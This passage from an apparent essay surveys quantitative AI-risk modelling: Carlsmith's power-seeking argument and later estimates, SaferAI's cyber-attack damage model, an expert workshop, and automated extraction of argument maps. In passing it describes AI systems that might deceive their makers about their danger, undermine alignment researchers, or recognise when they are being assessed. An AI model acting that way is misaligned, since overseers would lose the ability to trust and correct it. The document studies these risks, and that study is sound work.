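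The three researchers had language models break each guest's statements into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but had not stated. Each premise was labeled as a claim about a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for pairs of claims that could not both be true. They counted a conflict as a root disagreement if it would remain after the others were settled. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and produced the final version.

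On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that 82% had contradictory conclusions. The next table shows what the root disagreements were about. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
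| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The second question is close to Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, on which he and the superforecasters disagreed most.

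The method could easily miss disagreements about values, because speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong replied that their models recover unstated premises, and that 42.5% of all the value premises in the data were recovered this way. They added that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, who had months to bring out hidden values, also differed mainly about causes and forecasts. This second defence is fairly weak, because the institute asked for the probability of extinction or collapse, and people with different values can give the same answer.

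Definitions are even harder for an automated method to handle. They make up only about 4% of the root disagreements on existential risk, yet they caused trouble in almost every project where people had to put numbers on shared terms. Garfinkel and Carlsmith discovered that they meant different things by a word, but the podcast guests never spoke to each other and so had no chance to do the same. A model reading their transcripts could easily record a difference in meaning as a dispute about causes. The three researchers acknowledged that a conversation might clear up some of the conflicts they found and reveal others.

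Two people checked the first stage of the work by reviewing 200 of the extracted arguments. The data come from a single podcast whose guests often talk about science and technology, so values may come up less than they would in a parliament or a church. The method counts disagreements without measuring their size. LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about recovery counts as one root disagreement whether settling it would move either man's estimate by one percentage point or fifty.

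## What builders of other AI risk models reported

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to measure how much of a disagreement one question could resolve. People who built other kinds of AI risk model mostly reported a different benefit, that the work clarified their own thinking. They include a blogger who wrote equations for the growth of machine intelligence, a team that breaks cyber attacks into steps, and a student who had language models turn written arguments into diagrams. They disagree about how much to trust the resulting numbers.

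### A takeoff model built for understanding

An early account is a 2016 blog post, *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration*. Its author could now think about AI risk and feel that the concepts were "real, not just verbal", which had been the purpose of the project. The author also listed three new intuitions:

- Better cybersecurity norms would probably reduce the chance of an accidental "singleton", a single agent that controls everything.
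- Openness about how far AI projects have got would reduce the pressure to race.
- Widespread progress on alignment would improve the odds of a benevolent singleton, even if many projects were competing.

The model itself appears on the same blog as *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration*. It starts from a formula in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = work put into improving the system / recalcitrance

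Recalcitrance is the amount of work needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once the system does nearly all of this work itself, it works faster in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of intelligence, the extra work needed offsets the faster work, and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

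People often cite this feedback as a reason to expect a singleton, because the leading system would pull further and further ahead. The author pointed out that the argument works only if improving itself is the system's fastest way to progress. It might do better by earning money and buying hardware. The extended model therefore has two inputs, hardware (H), which a system can buy, and software (S), which it has to write for itself:

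intelligence = Hᵃ × Sᵇ

To gain intelligence as fast as possible, a system should spend a share b / (a + b) of its effort on software, which is half if a and b are equal. The price of hardware doesn't affect this share, because halving the price doubles the hardware that a given amount of effort buys, however the system divides its effort.

The dispute about a singleton depends partly on whether projects share their software. If they license it to each other, anyone can assemble a leading system when it is profitable, so a single winner is unlikely. If they keep it secret, the leading project could gain a large advantage. The author reached this more specific question without estimating any probabilities.

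The three intuitions have less support. The equations contain no term for cybersecurity, openness or alignment, so the intuitions presumably came from thinking about the problem while building the model rather than from solving the equations. The author called the intuitions loose sketches. Feeling that concepts have become real is also weak evidence that they are correct, since people can become fluent in a mistaken model.

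Talking to other people seems to have helped as much as the mathematics. While explaining why certain considerations belonged together, the author realised that the model described a world in which no project considers what the others might do. When the author asked people who worked on AI risk for their model of the situation, they tended to describe only the part they worked on, without explaining why it was more promising than the alternatives. The author therefore began asking what they had chosen not to work on, and why.

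### From a cyber attack to expected damage

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wants its models to produce a usable number. Its researchers estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI, beginning with cyber attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes their method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out in 2025. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, made up of a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team settled on nine scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts.
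2. Break the scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The team then divides the chance of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose an indicator of what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark of hacking tasks.
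5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Fit a distribution to each factor and draw values at random many times to get a range for the total damage.

The table shows the arithmetic for one scenario, with invented figures and no ranges.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
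| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $108 million | 5.4 |

An attempt succeeds only if the attackers get through every stage. Without AI, their chances of getting through three stages are 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. With AI, the chances rise to 60%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 18%. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for Carlsmith's reviewers, the extra attempts account for 41% of the increase in damage, the higher chance of success for 35%, and the new attackers for 24%. SaferAI uses a similar calculation to find which stages contribute most to the attackers' higher chance of success.

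Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware against a small business. They answered each question twice, before and after a discussion led by superforecasters. Each answer consisted of a best guess, upper and lower bounds, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team also tested language models as a cheaper source of estimates. In this scenario, the language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative.

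The experts told the team that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and the team found it easier to bring experts to a consensus on them. But some experts objected that the benchmark task in a question had little to do with the stage of the attack they had to estimate, and experts often interpreted even narrow questions in different ways. Carlsmith's reviewers also interpreted his much broader premises in different ways.

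The experts estimated that attackers without AI are more likely to fail at gaining administrator access to a computer than at spreading from that computer to others, and that the reverse is true for attackers using the best AI systems of late 2025. A company could use this result to decide which defences to strengthen even if it doubted the figure for total annual damage. However, the result comes from nine people's judgements about one scenario, and the team had not yet checked its models against real incidents. The team advised against using the estimates directly for decisions without further validation.

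SaferAI took inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a serious nuclear accident from the failures of individual parts. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the commission withdrew its support for some findings in 1979. But the study also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with faults of that kind. SaferAI hopes its early estimates will be useful in the same way, even if many turn out to be wrong.

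### Asking about the parts or the whole

When SaferAI presented this work online, a critic doubted that it gave better estimates than the much simpler method of describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them how much damage it would do each year. The critic expected the simpler method to work better even if the questions about each stage described the system fully, and thought its advantage was clearest when experts knew more about a system than its benchmark scores.

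The critic's main reason was that multiplying the factors leaves out how people react. Far more people may attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and companies will improve their defences if they lose a lot of money. In the invented example, if AI attracts 300 groups rather than 150, expected damage is $216 million. If companies instead push the chance of success back down to 10%, it is $60 million. An expert asked for the total can allow for both reactions, but one asked about a single stage cannot.

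The team replied that asking experts directly for a total relies more on their mental models. Since experts already interpret narrow questions differently, they might imagine very different scenarios when asked for a total. The team also wanted to know where the risk comes from, and a single total cannot show which precautions would help most. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they broke a problem into parts, but was not sure that the findings applied to this kind of model. It also conceded that any improvement in the individual answers might be lost when the model recombines them.

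The critic doubted that consensus on narrow questions was an advantage. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, the critic argued, they disagree about something the model leaves out. The consensus hides that disagreement in the model's structure, which the organisers chose and most of the experts might reject. The critic still wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if useful, and thought narrow data should inform a broader judgement.

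This is a serious objection for anyone who uses a model to find cruxes. Two experts could accept every figure in the "With AI" column as a starting point, yet one could expect $60 million in damage and the other $216 million, because they disagree about how companies and criminals will respond, and the table has no row for that. Asking experts to estimate both the parts and the total would at least reveal the problem, as it did when Kokotajlo answered Carlsmith's questions.

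Neither side had compared the two methods on the same cyber attacks, though the team said such a comparison would be interesting. Cyber attacks happen often enough for forecasters to learn within a few years which method was more accurate, but only if someone kept good records of the damage.

### What 22 experts could not settle

Many of the same difficulties came up at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, where 22 experts discussed how to model the risks of advanced AI. The paper focuses on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with some attention to loss of control. Its authors include people who built SaferAI's method and people who built a rival method based on Bayesian networks, so it is not an independent assessment of either.

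The rival method is meant to show whether a cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing deployment. It represents both defences and attackers' abilities as variables. But a standard Bayesian network, like the MTAIR map, cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Participants did not agree on which type of diagram suits which risk or on how much detail a model should have. Extra detail lets a model represent more of what happens, but each new quantity might be correlated with every existing one. A model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the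 malware evade detection.

Participants doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models. This partly conflicts with what SaferAI's experts said about narrow questions. Each narrow question may be easier to answer, but a model that contains more of them depends on more assumptions about how the answers are related. Experts who answer the questions may not notice this, because the model builder makes those assumptions later.

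The experts came closer to agreement on using several models. Different decisions may need different models, and a result that appears in models with different assumptions deserves more confidence. If the results differ, comparing the models can show which assumption matters most. Models can also support the same decision even when their estimates of the risk differ. For example, one might predict $60 million in damage and another $216 million, while the same precaution ranks first in both.

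Several participants were concerned about whether the models overestimate or underestimate risk. No team can model every way that people might misuse AI, so a total from a handful of scenarios is probably a lower bound. That may be good enough for comparing precautions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, since the danger could lie in scenarios that nobody modelled.

The workshop considered eliciting estimates from three sources. People who understand both a specialised field and AI give the most meaningful answers, but there are very few of them. Superforecasters might replace them for some questions, though participants were unsure whether this would work for technical ones, such as how much a language model helps with a particular stage of an attack. Participants disagreed most clearly about using language models to simulate experts. Some worried that the technique is new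 and has little evidence to support it, while others were eager to test it because human experts are scarce and expensive. The paper adds that using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is somewhat circular, especially if they become able to recognise when someone is assessing them.

Workshop participants regarded validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. They suggested testing parts of a model, since researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to check its predictions. For example, researchers could give novices a hacking task, randomly assign some of them an AI system, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with the model's estimate. Modellers can also check whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, though a stable ranking shows only that the model is consistent, not that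 it is accurate.

The experts also did not agree on how often modellers should update their work. They generally preferred updating after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, to relying on fixed dates alone. They wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption so that people could see which assumptions a new development had undermined.

Despite these disagreements, the paper describes a benefit much like the one the takeoff modeller reported. Building a risk model can clarify assumptions, reveal missing evidence and show which stages of an attack are hardest, even before anyone has filled in all the numbers.

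### Turning written arguments into models

If much of the benefit comes from building the model, it matters how much work that takes and who does it. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, Meyer (2025) estimated from team reports and the complexity of the models that the MTAIR approach required 200 to 400 hours of expert work per model. The figure includes consulting experts and eliciting probabilities, steps the MTAIR team does not appear to have completed for its original map, so it is better read as a rough estimate of the work the whole process takes than as a record of time spent.

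Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses language models to do this work. It first extracts the claims in a text and the causal links between them, then generates questions about the probability of each claim and looks for answers in the text. It produces a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen. Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's report, among other examples, and reported that it reduced weeks of manual work to minutes.

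In the first attempts, about half of the claims in the diagram were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and the probabilities had no visible connection to the source. Running the system again could produce a completely different structure. Meyer then extracted the structure and the probabilities separately, because they required different kinds of interpretation. He reported that this version worked, but described the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

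The time saved is therefore easier to establish than the diagram's accuracy. Someone who knows the argument well still has to check the diagram, and one that looks plausible but has two reversed arrows may take longer to correct than one that is obviously bad.

Another problem is that most writers express probabilities in words. Meyer noted that the same qualifying phrase might mean 0.6 to one reader and 0.9 to another. If a writer calls each of an argument's six premises "likely", those two readings give overall probabilities of about 5% and 53%. Carlsmith avoided much of this problem by giving a number for every premise, so success with his report is limited evidence that the system could handle an ordinary essay.

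Meyer thought MTAIR had shown that formal models of AI risk were feasible and that human labour was the main obstacle to producing more of them. In its own account, the team put more emphasis on experts using the same terms differently. Faster extraction does little about that problem, because a program that processes a hundred papers containing the word "mesa-optimizer" cannot ask their writers what they meant by it.

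Automation could also remove some of the benefit of building a model by hand. The takeoff modeller discovered a hidden assumption while explaining the model, and the MTAIR team learned how vague many safety agendas were by trying to connect them to the map. Someone who receives a finished diagram within minutes skips that work, though they may learn something from correcting the diagram. Meyer hoped people would use the saved time to compare many arguments, which no one could do by hand at 200 hours each.

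### What takeover models cannot borrow

The cyber models have advantages over Carlsmith's chain and the MTAIR map. Criminals attack companies every day, so there are records of how often they try and how much damage they do. MITRE ATT&CK gives modellers a shared vocabulary for the stages of an attack. Researchers can also run experiments on individual stages without endangering the public. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no shared catalogue of stages and no historical analogues to help modellers judge whether they have covered the important scenarios.

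Even the cyber records have gaps. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find out what they could do without it, the baseline that SaferAI's method requires. These gaps make the estimates less reliable, but better reporting and experiments could fill some of them.

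The lessons about asking experts questions probably apply to takeover models too. Experts can interpret the same words differently, and treating correlated quantities as independent can be dangerous, whether the subject is cyber crime or takeover. The critic's point about reactions missing from the model may apply even more strongly to a takeover, because the outcome depends heavily on how governments and companies respond to early warnings.

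The hope that errors will gradually come to light applies much less to a model like Carlsmith's. Several years of insurance claims could reveal that SaferAI's estimate for ransomware was ten times too high, but no similar record would show such an error in Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment. SaferAI had initially planned to extend its numerical method to loss of control, but said in its reply to the critic that it was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk.

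## Whether the participants changed their minds

Hardly anyone who built or reviewed these models has published a second estimate and explained what changed it. The Forecasting Research Institute did question the same people before and after its discussions and found only small shifts. For Carlsmith's report and the MTAIR map, the evidence comes from scattered remarks and a few later publications.

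| Who and when | What changed | Cause they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, by March 2022 | Overall risk by 2070, from about 5% to above 10% | No published reason |
| Carlsmith, October 2023 | Somewhat more sceptical of his own view, with no new figure | The superforecasters' low numbers and similar outside evidence |
| Carlsmith, November 2025 | More pessimistic, with no before-and-after figures | Writing out a plan for making advanced AI safe |
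| Garfinkel, 2021 | His view of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned | Reading Carlsmith's report |
| Shah, after reading the report | Overall risk, from 3% to about 4% | Deciding that one of his own entries was too low |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 to May 2023 | Median overall risk, from 0.3% to 1% | None for the group as a whole |
| Aschenbrenner, 2021 to 2024 | Expected human-level AI much sooner | Trends in AI progress |

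### A doubling without a stated reason

Carlsmith's note raising his estimate to more than 10% dates from May 2022, but he had already given the higher figure that March in a talk for Harvard Effective Altruism. He told the audience he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five (Incentives through Disempowerment). He had not settled on new figures for them, and he does not appear to have published a reason for the change.

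The rise could reflect modest changes to several premises. If he left Timelines and Catastrophe alone and raised the other four premises by the same ratio, the product would reach 10% with Incentives going from 80% to 94%, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 47%, and High-impact failures from 65% to 77%. When he wrote the report, his central estimate already moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and he told the Harvard audience that in some moods he could get up to 40% or higher. The new figure is only just outside the old range, but he evidently thought the change would last, since he added it to the report.

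The talk contains some hints about why Carlsmith raised his estimate. He worried that the number of premises in his argument biased the answer downwards, as Soares had objected in 2021. But he mentioned this as a further concern after giving his new figure, and he said separately that he had raised his probabilities for the premises themselves. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Lifland suggested that the framing might have biased Carlsmith's own estimate downwards as well as his readers'. Carlsmith added that review to the published reviews in October 2022, too late for it to explain the rise.

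The reviews could also have influenced him. He said he was "disturbed" by how much people disagreed, and that he was taking the disagreement into account in a hazy and not very principled way. It is hard to say whether this would have raised or lowered his estimate, which lay between the median (2%) and the mean (about 16%) of the ten reviews he had published by then.

Someone in the audience asked whether COVID-19 had shown that a warning can spur people to act. Carlsmith doubted it. People he knew who worked on preventing the next pandemic had found governments' responses disappointing, and he feared something similar with AI. This is a reason to be pessimistic about Disempowerment, one of the premises whose probability he had raised, but he did not offer it as an explanation for the increase.

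### Moved by the numbers but not by the arguments

Carlsmith gave a much fuller explanation in October 2023, when he published the superforecasters' results. He wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, in their direction. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does, so lowering his estimate again for each new person who says so would count the same evidence twice.

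He still thought consistency required him to lower his estimate of the risk a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower numbers had to make him less worried, because a consistent person cannot expect to move an estimate in the same direction whatever the evidence shows. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Carlsmith was at 12% and would have moved to 15% if the superforecasters' numbers had been similar to his or higher. If he had thought there was a 50% chance that their numbers would be lower, learning that they were lower should take him to 9%, because the average of 15% and 9% is 12%. If he had been 75% sure that they would be lower, he should fall only to 11%, since 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 15% is also 12%. Carlsmith made no forecast in advance, but he thought he would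 have considered lower numbers more likely, which supports a small reduction. Knowing the result may have influenced his recollection, and writing down a forecast beforehand would have avoided this.

Besides the superforecasters' review of his report, he cited the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had produced a similar pattern. He also noted that neither financial markets nor academic economists seemed to expect the explosive economic growth that he thought advanced AI might bring. Together, this evidence made him more sceptical of his inside view.

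Carlsmith had written that superforecasters generally reach lower numbers "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". One participant in the tournament replied that most superforecasters there had not engaged in any depth, and that the participant's own subgroup had hardly argued at all. If so, their low numbers are weaker evidence of how the case for concern looks to someone who has studied it. The objection applies less to the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, since they had to answer questions about each premise and many published written reviews.

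Carlsmith's response in 2023 is the clearest case of the exercise itself changing a participant's overall view. He gave some weight to other people's disagreement, which he could have done even if Good Judgment had asked only for a single overall number. People who build models to find cruxes usually hope to change minds about particular premises, but nobody persuaded him that a particular premise was less likely.

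### Changes that came from working through the argument

Rohin Shah, who had helped draw the diagram that MTAIR grew out of, estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises without looking at Carlsmith's own. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his estimates gave an overall probability of 3%. He then decided that his estimate for the fourth premise, High-impact failures, was too low, and revised the overall figure to about 4%. If he changed only that premise, he must have raised its probability by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%. He did not say why he reconsidered, so he may have noticed the problem himself or compared his figures with Carlsmith's.

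Shah's revision is tiny, and he said that the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. But few other participants recorded an independent answer and then corrected a specific entry. Shah said which premise had changed, so readers can see what he reconsidered, unlike with Carlsmith's move to above 10%.

Garfinkel reported a larger change in his thinking but gave no figures for it. He told Open Philanthropy that the report's discussion of why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most. Optimists usually argue that people would not use such systems. In his Harvard talk, Carlsmith illustrated this argument with a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat as soon as it arrives. The makers would soon recall the robot, and people would stop buying it.

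Carlsmith gave several reasons why dangerous AI systems might be different. A company could gain a great deal from a system while the rest of the world bore most of the risk, and competition could push it to skip precautions. As more groups become able to build such systems, the chance that at least one will be reckless rises. A system might also deceive its makers about how dangerous it is, although in that case they would not know they were using a dangerous system.

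This discussion bears most directly on High-impact failures, which requires that people deploy misaligned systems. Garfinkel put that premise at 50%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 65%. He disagreed mainly about Alignment difficulty, and he found the report's treatment of instrumental convergence its least convincing part. The report therefore seems to have influenced him most on a point where he and Carlsmith ended up close, and to have done little to resolve their main disagreement. Without an earlier figure from Garfinkel, it is unclear how far apart they were on High-impact failures before he read the report.

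In November 2025, Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, the company that develops the AI system Claude. He said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had spent much of the previous year setting out in writing the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligent AI, and that thinking it through in such detail had made him more pessimistic.

He summarizes the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people could align superintelligent systems without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to get those advances from less capable AI systems, whose work would be increasingly hard to check and which might be trying to undermine them. They would also face commercial and political pressure, and some mistakes would be too dangerous to learn from by trial and error.

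This exercise resembles the account of what survival requires that Soares and Lifland had asked for in their reviews, though it had no probabilities to multiply. Soares expected survival to look harder once someone wrote out the conditions, and Carlsmith's experience fits that prediction, though he did not draw the connection himself. He still thought the plan more promising than some of its prominent critics did.

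In the same post, Carlsmith put the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. This appears to be his latest public estimate, but we can't tell from it whether he has changed his mind since 2022. His earlier figure of more than 10% covered catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070, while the new one has no deadline and does not depend on the six premises. He said in 2021 that a later date would raise his numbers, so he could give a higher figure in 2025 without having changed his view. He has also restated the argument in a chapter, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", which his CV lists in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of any reviewer, is one of the book's three editors.

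### Later events and new people

The superforecasters' figures changed considerably between their isolated answers in September 2022 and the final medians of May 2023. Their medians for Timelines and overall risk rose, while those for Disempowerment and Catastrophe fell.

The team discussions and the arrival of new members could both have moved the medians. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, which could explain why Timelines rose but does not obviously explain why Disempowerment fell.

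New members alone could account for the rise in the overall risk. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 2% and 5%, a median of 0.3%. Three others join with 1%, 1% and 3%. The median of all eight is now 1%, the same rise as in the real project, and none of the original five has changed their forecast. Without individual answers from May 2023, nobody can separate the causes, so the rise is not evidence that discussion made superforecasters more worried.

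Among the reviewers, Aschenbrenner has made the most striking public change of view. In 2021 he gave a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. In essays published in June 2024, he argued that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027, because computing power and algorithms had been improving steadily and very quickly. APS systems and artificial general intelligence are defined differently, but the two positions are incompatible on any reasonable reading of the terms. His 2024 argument rested on AI progress, and he does not appear to have credited Carlsmith's questionnaire with any part in the change.

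If Aschenbrenner raised Timelines to 90% and kept his other five figures, his overall risk would rise from about 0.5% to 1.9%. That total would probably be wrong, because his figure for Disempowerment should rise as well. If advanced AI arrived early, people would have less of the experience with other capable AI that he had been counting on. He does not seem to have answered the six questions again.

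The reviewers who were already the most worried have stayed worried. In 2025, Soares published a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked together on a detailed scenario, published the same year, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Neither publication answers Carlsmith's questions, and none of the three reviewers appears to have said that reviewing his report changed their views. Their 2021 and 2022 reviews already contained estimates of 30% or more, so their later work could reflect the same opinions.

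### Changes that an overall estimate does not reveal

A person can change their mind about individual claims without changing their overall probability. Omar, in the three-claim model, gave 40%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 4%. After seeing better AI systems he might double the first figure to 80%, and after watching a government shut down a dangerous one he might halve the third to 25%. He would still report 4%. Conversely, Carlsmith became more sceptical of his conclusion in 2023 without giving up any of the arguments for it.

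People can also come to understand an opponent better without changing their reasons or their probabilities. Much of the written exchange between Carlsmith and Garfinkel had this effect. Garfinkel remarked that he could not see how a feedforward network with fixed weights could plan, however large it was. (Such a network passes information in one direction and has stopped learning.) Carlsmith thought it could, since it might compare possible actions internally before choosing one. The remark helped reveal that they used the word "planning" differently, which their probabilities would not have shown.

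Carlsmith also conceded a point to Garfinkel, who noted that large groups of people and machines, not individuals, do the engineering and science that an APS system would have to automate. The first such "system" might therefore be a loose network of thousands of separate AI models. Garfinkel was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking comes from the way these models interact than one where a single model seeks power. Carlsmith agreed, and called a related point important and useful, but he did not want people to conclude that a modular system would have none of the problems he described. None of the six premises distinguishes a single model from a network of them, so the spreadsheet has no place to record this agreement.

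Garfinkel and Carlsmith made less progress on Garfinkel's example of a human couch potato. Garfinkel thought that talking about an AI system's "objectives" makes such an unambitious character seem much harder to build than it is, like strapping thousands of rockets to an object so precisely that it stays still. Carlsmith replied that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. He worried about a couch potato with superhuman abilities, although he acknowledged that some people who are very good at science are unambitious in other ways. Each could now state the other's concern more precisely, but Garfinkel's 15% for Alignment difficulty stayed in the published spreadsheet.

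Carlsmith learned from the superforecasters that people disagree about one of his premises more than he had thought. In his March 2022 talk, he skipped the question of whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, saying it was "rarely the crux". The superforecasters later gave that premise less than half the probability he had. He did not adopt their figure, but anyone who now presents the argument to a new audience has good reason to include that step.

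### Why so few changes are on record

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for probabilities only after they had read the report, so there are no earlier figures to compare with their answers. Asking some of them before they had met any of its arguments would have been hard anyway. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel, Soares and Shah, among others, for their input on earlier stages of the project, and Garfinkel said he would have changed his views on more points if he had not already encountered many of them in drafts and conversations. Some of the persuasion therefore happened before anyone started to record it. It may also have gone both ways, since Carlsmith's original 5% could already reflect these readers' objections.

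Carlsmith recalled that his team at Open Philanthropy wanted a thoughtful outsider, even one who did not trust its staff, to be able to understand its views on AI and then either be persuaded or tell the team where it was going wrong. The team expected most readers not to engage so closely, but thought the possibility was good for its own thinking. The published reviews give good accounts of where reviewers thought the team was going wrong. Recording changes of mind was not the project's purpose, and nobody went back to ask whether anyone had been persuaded.

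The changes of mind that people publish are unlikely to be typical. Carlsmith had a report to annotate and an audience that wanted to know his current estimate, whereas a reviewer whose estimate fell from 2% to 1% would have little reason to announce it. The anonymous reviewers' later views are especially hard to trace. People who build a public career on AI risk write about it for years, so the later views of Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland are much easier to find than those of a philosopher who reviewed one report and returned to other work.

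There is even less evidence about MTAIR's members. They reported learning how vague many safety agendas were, which is a change in understanding, but none appears to have said that building the map changed their estimate of the risk. The recent comments listed on the Alignment Forum profile of Englander, one of the project's leaders, include no such statement. In one of them, he suspected that he was giving a polemical post about forecasts of advanced AI less credence than he should because of its condescending tone, and asked whether others did the same.

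If Englander's suspicion is right, people's own explanations of why they did or did not change their minds are also incomplete. He noticed the tone's effect only because it made the post hard to finish. Carlsmith raised a similar concern in 2025, when he wrote that working at an AI company could distort his future views through colleagues' opinions or financial incentives. He planned to stay in touch with people who see the subject differently, but he did not promise to resist every move towards his colleagues' views, because some of what he learns there may be true. If his estimate changes again, he may find it hard to tell which of these influences changed it.
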